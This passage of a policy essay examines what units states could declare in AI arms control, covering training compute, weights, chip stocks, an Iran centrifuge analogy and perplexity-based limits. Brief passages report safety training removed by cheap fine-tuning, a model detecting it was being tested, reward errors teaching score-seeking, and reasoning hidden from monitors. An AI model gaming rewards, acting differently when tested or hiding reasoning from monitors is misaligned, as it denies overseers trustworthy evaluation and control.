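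That rate is an average, and it probably overstates the gains for small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of the period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, while Ho's estimates put the total at about 22,000-fold. Most of the rest came from a few changes, especially the switch to the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. Its advantage grows with the size of the training run, so a state with few chips might gain much less from published methods than the average suggests.

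Progress can also be faster than the average when many people work on one narrow target. In a public contest run by the programmer Keller Jordan, entrants trained a small language model to a fixed level of loss as quickly as they could on eight H100s. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under three minutes in January 2025. The number and type of chips stayed the same, so counting chips would not have revealed the improvement. Some of the gain came from using the chips more fully and some from needing less arithmetic, though techniques that work on a tiny model often fail on a large one.

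The long-run estimates end in 2023, before developers put large amounts of compute into later training and into letting models reason at length. They are the best-measured rates of progress in initial training, but they leave out much of the improvement since then.

### Later training

After the main training run, developers train the model further. They may *fine-tune* it, which means adjusting the weights with a smaller set of chosen examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

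The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for this stage. Its researchers took a finished model, V3, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check. On a difficult American mathematics exam, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. The extra training used 512 chips for 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours, which is less than 4 percent of the 2.79 million chip-hours used to train V3.

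A government that had watched the original run and missed the second one would have badly underestimated the model's mathematics. It would also have had trouble catching the second run, since 512 chips working for eight days look like any other job in a data center. (The gain was largest where answers are easy to check, and it would be a mistake to expect 55 points on everything.)

Reinforcement learning may be becoming more visible as developers spend more on it. When Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into the original training. Reinforcement learning on that scale needs a big data center, but DeepSeek's experience shows that much less can be enough to change what a model can do.

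### Scaffolding and elicitation

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to measure improvements that come after the main training run. Davidson and colleagues looked at tools, better instructions, scaffolding, methods for choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain as each. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

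Since then, the gains have become harder to express as a multiple. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on the benchmark rose from 62.7 percent with the standard setup to 99.9 percent with the provider adapter. On games that the model solved both ways, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter. Nobody can say how much extra training would have closed the same gap on the standard setup.

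Models have also begun to build their own scaffolding. In another of ARC Prize's trials, Astra could write and run programs while it played. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat and one for predicting patrols, and finally one to check its predictions against what happened. None of these programs existed when the test started, so a state's declaration of its scaffolding could become outdated within hours.

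Good scaffolding, the software around a model, can make an AI system capable even on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available model with 176 billion parameters. Frieder removed some of the model's parts and compressed most of the rest to three bits per parameter, so that it fit on one workstation graphics card. At three bits each, even the full 176 billion parameters would take only about 66 gigabytes. The scaffolding had the model test guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files for later.

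The system ran for nine hours on that one card, without an internet connection, and scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition. Astra's 70.3 percent came from different games, so the two figures do not show which system is better. As a rough comparison, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.81 percent when ARC Prize tested it in October. Frieder credits many design and training choices working together, with no single decisive one, which makes it less likely that states could find one item of software to declare.

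A sister competition, on the older ARC-AGI-2 test, was close to a controlled experiment because the organizers gave entrants about the same hardware in 2025 and 2026 (four modest chips for twelve hours). Faisal reports that the winning score rose from 24.03 to 91.25 percent. Entrants in the second year did start from better freely available models, which other people had produced with large training runs.

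Elicitation is harder still to observe, because it can consist of knowing what to type. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised a model's accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. The ability was already in the weights, but the model's owners could not have declared an ability they did not know about.

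Developers have since trained models to reason this way without being told, so the instruction no longer makes much difference, but the user's skill still matters. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges GPT-6.2 Astra extremely capable but poor at working out what its user wants, and thinks it is most useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence. Two ministries with the same model could therefore get quite different results.

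### Computing power at the time of use

A model can often do better if it uses more compute on a question, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and picking the best. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. The extra compute roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong. A factor of 172 is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added an average of roughly 1.6 percentage points.

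The tests of GPT-6 Astra in September show how much this depends on everything else. Users can set how hard the model should think. ARC Prize ran it at six settings on both setups, and four of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| Medium | 38.6%, for $48,090 | 98.4%, for $19,285 |
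| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

On the standard setup, with the same weights and software, the score ranges from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on reasoning effort. With the adapter, effort makes almost no difference. Good memory seems to provide most of the gain that extra reasoning provides without it, so the effects of scaffolding and extra compute cannot simply be added together.

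The costs run in an unexpected direction too. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting on both setups, probably because a model that thinks harder about each move needs fewer moves. So the effort setting is a poor measure of the compute actually used, and more spending did not mean a better result. (Nor did more effort always help. On the standard setup, no reasoning beat a little reasoning by a wide margin, and it is not obvious why.)

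Running a model takes physical resources, namely chips and electricity, but an operator can reassign chips from training or from paying customers with a few commands. A data center that answers office workers' questions on Monday can run thousands of copies of a model on one military problem on Tuesday, and may use about the same amount of electricity on both days. Daley points out that a state can gain new capabilities this way without a new training run, so a system that monitors training runs would miss them.

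### Why not count the weights?

Weights lack almost every property that made missiles countable. They look like the natural thing to declare because, like missiles, they are the finished product, and the rest of the system can do nothing without them.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on an inexpensive portable drive. Sending it over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A state that truthfully declared one copy in the morning could therefore have fifty by evening, each in a different place.

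A state could honestly declare who holds its models and still be wrong, because someone else could have a copy it doesn't know about. A stolen file stays where it was, so the theft wouldn't show up in a count the way a stolen tank would. In March 2023, about a week after Meta started sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 distinct ways an attacker could steal a developer's weights.

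The contents of the file can change as easily as the number of copies. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and colleagues (2023) used one graphics processor and less than $200 to train one of Meta's models to stop refusing harmful requests. The model was otherwise about as capable as before. Anyone who had declared that it refused such requests would have had to revise the declaration. One of Frieder's competition entries even replaced its weights six hours into a nine-hour test.

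States could give each model file a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. If two fingerprints match, the files are identical. But changing a single parameter gives a completely different fingerprint, so a mismatch could mean a new model or a trivial edit. Fingerprints would help confirm that a model is one a state has already described, but they wouldn't help find models it has left out.

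Finally, a model's abilities can pass into another model without anyone transferring the file. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek's engineers used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by their reasoning model R1 or its predecessors, to train a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The small model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems on the mathematics exam mentioned above. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the same small model instead, it solved only 47 percent. *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) reports strong mathematical reasoning from a model trained on just 1,000 examples for 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

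A distilled model usually performs worse than its teacher, and the small models in these experiments were already fairly good at mathematics. But a state can improve its own model by training it on enough of a foreign model's answers, and neither country's inventory of weights would show that it had done so.

### Is counting AI a category error?

Some critics conclude from facts like these that arms control has nothing to offer for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing both mistake AI for a class of weapons that states can count and cap. They see it as a general-purpose capability, more like an industrial base, and think states compete over its inputs. A single model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email and part of a protein design on the same day "with no inspectable change in inventory".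 They add that chip-hours, model weights, engineering talent and electricity are unsuited to inspections or ceilings.

According to a note at the end of the article, an AI model, Anthropic's Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section containing this argument. The ideas came from a conversation between Claude and one of the two human authors, and both authors edited the text. The passage is therefore weaker evidence of what experienced arms controllers think than the byline would suggest, though this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

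The point about use is correct, and it rules out declaring a number of "offensive AI systems". It is a weaker objection to declaring inputs. A truck can also switch from carrying flour to carrying ammunition with no change in inventory, but an army's neighbors would still want to know whether it has five hundred trucks or fifty thousand.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy proposal is the best reply to their claim that nothing can be inspected. They want the United States to hold China back by controlling industrial chokepoints: lithography tools, chip designs and other semiconductor intellectual property, advanced packaging, the movement of talent, electricity generation, and the engineering networks around leading chip factories. About half of these are large physical things. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and each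 machine is about the size of a bus. Packaging factories have a measurable output, and power stations are very easy to find and measure. Intellectual property and engineering networks are harder to count, and a headcount of engineers would be a poor measure of their skill.

The policy they prefer also depends on counting. A government that wants to deny chips to a rival has to know roughly how many the rival already has, or it cannot tell whether the denial is working.

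They reasonably answer that a seller can count its own sales without trusting the buyer, while a declaration requires one government to believe another. But even sellers' counts don't always show where chips end up or who uses them. Dodge and Hochberg cite a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the true destination of servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven organizations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. Cloud services let customers use chips located in another country, so an accurate count of the chips inside China would still understate what China can use.

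Much of the article is about caps, though, and a state that only reports its data centers has not capped anything. Daley proposes the more modest aim of warning. States would declare large training runs in advance, and an international body would check the records, while development continued. He accepts that this monitors only an indicator of capability, and that better algorithms or more reasoning during use will make the indicator less reliable. A declaration also gives no warning if the other side learns of the run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

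The category-error argument therefore goes too far when it denies that there is anything to count. It is stronger as an argument about how much threat a given count represents. The United States took about eight years to multiply its missile warheads by 4.3, and that increase was enough to make the SALT I freeze misleading. If training methods keep improving at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a fixed stock of chips can do 4.3 times as much useful training after about 17 months. Better scaffolding could raise capability further. A developer can also test a better training method indoors, on chips that the state has already declared, so rivals have no equivalent of a missile flight test to observe.

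## What unit could an AI declaration use when copies cost almost nothing?

A declaration needs a unit of account, which is the thing it counts together with the rules for counting it. European armies used the battle tank, among other things. An AI declaration could use any of at least eight units, and a government choosing among them would want to know five things:

- whether something scarce stops the number from jumping overnight;
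- whether outsiders can see any of it;
- whether it rises with the abilities that other governments fear;
- whether it will mean the same thing in a year;
- how much a state gives away by reporting it.

A count of tanks does reasonably well on all five, but every AI unit fails at least one.

| Unit | Bounded? | Visible to outsiders? | Rises with what others fear? | Same meaning in a year? | What it gives away |
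|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | No | No | Barely | No | Very little |
| Running copies | Yes, by chips | Only through the chips | Yes, for a given model | No | How the state uses its chips |
| Training FLOP | Yes, by chips and time | Partly | Loosely | No | How efficient its developers are |
| Installed FLOP per second | Yes | Mostly | Loosely | For the hardware, but not for what it can do | The size of its computing industry |
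| Inference output per day | Yes, by chips | No | Poorly across different models | No | Demand and efficiency |
| Effective compute | Only the hardware part | Only the hardware part | Fairly well | Yes, if the baseline stays fixed | Its lead in methods |
| Capability index | No | For released models | Well | Only if the tests stay hard enough | How good its secret models are |
| Time to reach a capability | No | No | Very well | No | Almost everything |

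### Copies and the chips that run them

The number of models would clearly be a poor unit. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosts more than two million, but most are variants of a much smaller number of originals, and an engineer can make another variant in an afternoon.

A count of running copies is closer to what other governments care about, because it resembles a count of workers. DeepSeek published enough data to estimate one in March 2025, when it reported on a day of running its V3 and R1 models for the public. The service used an average of 1,814 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It produced 168 billion tokens that day, or about 1.94 million a second, and each user received about 21 tokens a second. Dividing the total rate by the rate per user gives roughly 92,600 streams of text at any moment, or 51 per chip.

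A declaration that counts running copies would still need to define a copy. DeepSeek spread about one set of weights across each group of 144 chips, and a group could serve thousands of users at the same time. A state could therefore report one copy per group if it counted sets of weights in memory, or thousands if it counted conversations.

Suppose that a state has 100,000 of these chips and counts each stream as one copy, working day and night at 21 tokens a second. It can run

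100,000 × 51 = 5.1 million copies.

Now its engineers find a way to halve the computing cost of each token, perhaps by storing the weights in fewer bits. The same chips can run

100,000 × 102 = 10.2 million copies.

The state has added 5.1 million digital workers, more than the labor force of Denmark, but its next declaration still lists 100,000 chips. The cost could halve quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Even at the ninefold rate, the price halves in less than four months, though some of the fall came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

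(The figure of 51 per chip should not be taken too literally for newer systems. DeepSeek's users were mostly having short conversations, and an agent that keeps a long project in memory takes up much more of a chip.)

Once a state's chips are all busy, making another copy of a model's weights does not let it run any more AI. A state with a million chips and one copy of the weights can run far more AI than a state with one chip, even if the second state has a million copies. Because copying is nearly free, the limit is the hardware rather than the model, and installed computing power is the most reliable thing a state can count.

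FLOP per second is still an imperfect measure of that hardware. To produce each token, a chip must read much of the model from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, has about 15 percent of the H100's rated FLOP per second but faster memory. A declaration in H100-equivalents would count an H20 as 0.15 of an H100, although it performs about as well as an H100 on some inference work.

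Tokens per day would avoid this problem, but tokens from different models are not equally useful. With better memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on ARC-AGI-3 while producing much less text. A rival watching daily output would have concluded that OpenAI's system had become weaker.

### Training FLOP and effective compute

States could also declare the compute used in their largest training run, but that figure may not track capability well. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. His colleague Jared Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding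 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had only said "most" models, and that the strongest may have used more. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that new methods since then are worth a threefold increase in compute. If he is right, repeating Fable 5 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, but the compute needed for the same model fell by two thirds in less than a year.

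States would also have to agree on which FLOP to count. Nesov often gives the number format along with a compute figure, which matters because many chips perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A declaration would need to state the format too. It would also need rules on whether to count the compute used for reinforcement learning, for generating artificial training data, and for training any older model the developer started from.

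*Effective compute* is an attempt to correct for better methods. For a training run it is

E = N × F × U × T × A.

Effective compute is N × F × U × T × A, where N is the number of chips, F is the rated FLOP per second of each chip, U is the share of that speed the run achieves, T is the time in seconds, and A is the efficiency of the developer's methods compared with an agreed baseline. For 100,000 H100s running for thirty days at 40 percent of their rated speed, the product of the first four terms is about 10²⁶. A developer with baseline methods (A = 1) therefore gets about 10²⁶ units of effective compute, and one whose methods are three times as efficient gets about 3 × 10²⁶ from the same chips in the same time.

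An outsider can see some of these terms much better than others:

- N leaves traces in purchases, buildings and power lines.
- F is on the manufacturer's data sheet, once the outsider knows the type of chip.
- U is mostly hidden. A power meter can show that the chips are busy, but not how much of the work is useful.
- T is partly visible, because the building draws power for weeks, though nobody outside knows when one job ended and another began.
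- A is invisible.

Analysts can only estimate A by working backward from models' capabilities and training compute. Epoch AI does this for the whole field by attributing to better software the improvement that extra compute does not explain. To let others check its A, a state would have to give them its models' test scores and training compute, which would already tell them most of what they wanted to know.

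Other governments might prefer to have the scores alone. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single number, so it stays useful after individual tests become too easy. It measures what other governments fear more closely than any count of hardware does. But the best score can change a lot between yearly declarations, and Epoch AI finds that it grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. An index also covers only models that someone has tested, so it can't set an upper limit on the abilities of a model that a state keeps secret.

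### How the Iran deal counted centrifuges

The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran solved a similar problem fairly well. They too needed to measure productive capacity when the machines varied in efficiency.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules drift outward, which leaves the gas near the center a little richer in uranium-235. Engineers connect thousands of centrifuges in stages, and each stage further enriches the output of the one before.

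Separative work measures how much sorting this takes. Its unit is the SWU, and the formula is

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed (F here is a weight, not a chip's speed), and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Putting these numbers into the formula gives 193 SWU. By the usual international yardstick, one bomb needs about 28 kilograms of enriched uranium, which takes roughly 5,400 SWU to make.

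The formula contains nothing about centrifuges. A slow machine and a fast one have to do the same 5,400 SWU of work, so the time a state needs to produce material for one bomb, known as its *breakout time*, is simply

breakout time = work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × output per centrifuge).

The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, each of which does about 0.9 SWU a year. That gives

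5,400 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2 years.

Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas, and starting with this partly sorted material would save about 950 SWU. That cuts the breakout time to 4,450 ÷ 4,554 years, or just under one year, close to the one-year minimum that American negotiators wanted. Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running and several tons of low-enriched uranium. Starting from that uranium would have left only about 1,460 SWU of work, so the same formula gives about two months. American officials had estimated two to three months.

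A limit on the number of centrifuges would have failed without a limit on their type. Iran was developing the IR-6, which outside experts credit with around 6 SWU a year. If Iran had replaced its 5,060 machines one for one, the count would have stayed the same and the breakout time would have fallen to

4,450 ÷ (5,060 × 6) ≈ 0.15 years, or less than eight weeks.

Better machines also make a secret plant easier to hide, since about 760 IR-6s can match all 5,060 IR-1s. The deal therefore allowed Iran to enrich uranium only with IR-1s for ten years. Iran put about a thousand faster machines into storage under international seal, and could test newer types only in small numbers and without keeping the enriched uranium. Inspectors also monitored the production of rotors, the tubes that spin inside a centrifuge, so that Iran could not easily build undeclared machines.

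The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then installed thousands of advanced centrifuges and enriched uranium to 60 percent, and by July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

### What would an AI breakout time require?

The equivalent formula for AI is easy to write:

training time = work needed ÷ (chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × efficiency of methods).

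Suppose two governments agree that some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods. At the same speed as before, a state with 100,000 H100s could reach it in about 29 days. If its researchers make training three times as efficient, the same chips could reach it in less than ten days.

That is already a much shorter warning than the year the Iran deal provided, but the bigger difficulty is that the amount of arithmetic a dangerous AI capability requires isn't fixed. Physics set the 5,400 SWU, so no Iranian scientist could discover a way to make bomb-grade uranium with less sorting. For AI, the two governments would have to choose a figure, and it would start to go out of date as soon as researchers found a better method. They would also have to define the capability, which is harder than defining bomb-grade uranium as 90 percent enriched.

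States would then need some control over efficiency, as the Iran deal had over centrifuges. Rated chip speed poses no problem, but better training methods do, because ideas can't be locked in storage as centrifuges can. A new centrifuge also takes years of testing and a factory to build it, while a new algorithm may be a few hundred lines of code.

A model that anyone can download also gives a state a head start, as low-enriched uranium does, because someone has already done most of the work. With low-enriched uranium, a little over a quarter of the enrichment work for a bomb remains, while DeepSeek's gains in mathematics took less than 4 percent more training. In December 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia, but a state cannot give up a model file in a way another government could trust.

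An AI declaration could still borrow one feature of the Iran deal. Iran declared its centrifuges, their types and its stock of uranium, and left other governments to calculate its breakout time from those figures. A state could likewise declare its chips, and other governments could estimate its AI capability using their own guesses about how efficient its methods are. A government whose own developers lead the field could reasonably use their efficiency as a rough upper limit for everyone else. A government that is behind would have no such guide and would probably be more worried.

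### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed another unit, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The proposal was for limits on AI developers, not declarations between states, but any shared limit needs a unit that two parties that distrust each other can accept.

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

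OpenAI measures its models after initial training but before reinforcement learning, using a fixed sample of its own code excluded from the training data. It reports the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

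Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of modern AI consists of training a very good predictor on a huge amount of data and then harnessing the resulting intelligence. A single measure of the predictor's quality should therefore track many abilities at once, including some that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also take this measurement before they begin reinforcement learning, the stage at which he thinks some of the risk enters.

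Perplexity also avoids the common problem of models getting too good for a test. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, an exam of academic subjects on which the best score rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to the 90.2 percent that GPT-4.1 scored in 2025. Because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, there was little room left for improvement, and companies stopped reporting the results. A perplexity test also needs no scaffolding or skill at writing instructions. Two laboratories testing the same model on the same text should get nearly the same number, which can't be said of ARC-AGI-3.

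Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the statement does not specify a number for this limit or who would check compliance.

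Any such number might soon be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between roughly 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in less than three months, so the whole drop could happen between two yearly declarations. However, the trend is based on few models and a small sample of code, and it may not continue.

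#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures and explaining why he would not base a limit on them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but finds three drawbacks to using it to set a limit.

The measure leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心's article gives the figures that Kaplan compares, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

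| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the considerably more capable o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279 while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although they came almost three years apart. A state that declared only its models' perplexity during those years would have reported almost no progress.

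Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures this gap across 19 models with downloadable weights. Capability scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure the ratio would hold, and a real cap would push developers to look for improvements elsewhere.

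Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the finished product. For example, they could change how they finish the initial training or train toward a slightly different goal. Customers would not object, because they do not pay for low perplexity. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains that letter, but it could be extremely capable at everything else.

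Finally, Kaplan worries that a cap would lead developers to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Mistakes in how the training software rewards a model can then teach it to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, the four models in its latest family scored from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. He also accepts OpenAI's opposite concern, that models with stronger initial training can do more reasoning where monitors cannot see it.

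The first of these objections matters most for a declaration between states. A state that only reports its models' perplexity has less reason to inflate it than a company facing a cap, although it might still want to look weaker than it is. But even an honest report would not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the gains since 2024.

Two countries' numbers would not be comparable either, unless they used the same text. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for its first Claude model down to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model. These losses are far below OpenAI's, but they don't show that Anthropic's models are better. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Ivanov avoided this problem by testing every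 model on material that appeared after its training data ended, and by correcting for the different ways that models divide text into tokens. Two governments could do the same with new text that neither had seen.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research the models do themselves. States would still need access to each other's models. Ivanov could download the models he used, but rival governments worry most about the models a state keeps to itself. To check a perplexity score, a foreign government would need at least enough access to run its own text through the model and confirm that it was the right one. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

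## What would a declared national stock of AI chips tell other states?

A state cannot quickly double its stock of AI chips, so the stock is an obvious thing to declare. Public estimates put the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Published figures for China's share range from 5 to 15 percent, and much of the difference comes from counting rules. If two governments used different rules, they could exchange honest totals and each conclude that the other was lying.

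### What would be on the list?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have already drafted a detailed chip declaration as part of a much more ambitious treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not currently want this, but the treaty's inventory of chips would work in much the same way without the ban.

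Under Article V, each state has 120 days to send an international technical body a register of its chip clusters, listing each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state must update the register at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the technical body has to approve the move. A broken chip stays on the register until inspectors have certified its destruction, since a state could otherwise write off working chips and keep them. New START similarly combined a database with notices of changes.

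The same article requires states to consolidate their chips by putting every cluster above a minimum size in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely. A state that only wanted to reassure its neighbors could skip consolidation, but inspectors would then have many more sites to visit.

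The smallest cluster that must be declared has 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few private individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft treaty begins to require monitoring, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, which it bans. Scher and colleagues admit that the minimum would be hard to enforce, because undeclared clusters may become quite difficult to find below about 100 chips. An exchange meant only for reassurance could set a much higher minimum, just as the Vienna Document leaves rifles out of the weapons that states must list.

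The draft covers any set of chips that share a building or a fast network and have enough combined speed or memory, which avoids the problem of defining an AI chip. The memory rule matters for chips like the H20, which has a low rated speed but 96 gigabytes of memory. Fourteen H20s would exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, but exceeding the speed limit would take more than a hundred.

Epoch AI, whose data underlie nearly all the public estimates, starts from products instead. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers accelerators from five companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The draft treaty defines the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed. The two rules agree for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast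 on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but runs no faster at 8 bits would count as one H100 under the treaty's rule and half of one under Epoch AI's.

China's official totals show how much the number format can matter. In October 2023 six Chinese government agencies set a national target of more than 300 EFLOPS of computing power by 2025, where one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. Analysts usually take the official totals to mean 32-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, but 989 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. So 300 EFLOPS could mean

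- 4.5 million H100s at 32 bits;
- 303,000 H100s at 16 bits;
- 152,000 H100s at 8 bits.

The target also included ordinary servers, and the agencies wanted 35 percent of the capacity to be for AI. Without a breakdown by chip type, nobody can use such a total to work out how many accelerators the country has.

States would also have to agree on when a chip enters the count. Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the manufacturer books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on, and leaves out unsold chips. A few months matter because the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. A stock growing at this rate rises by a quarter in three months, so even the treaty's 90-day updates would often be well out of date. A yearly figure from 1 January might be only half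 the true total by autumn.

### Whose chips are they?

Suppose an American company owns 100,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips are part of the United States' stock if states count by owner, Malaysia's if they count by location, and China's if they count by user. The choice matters because much of the industry rents chips across borders like this.

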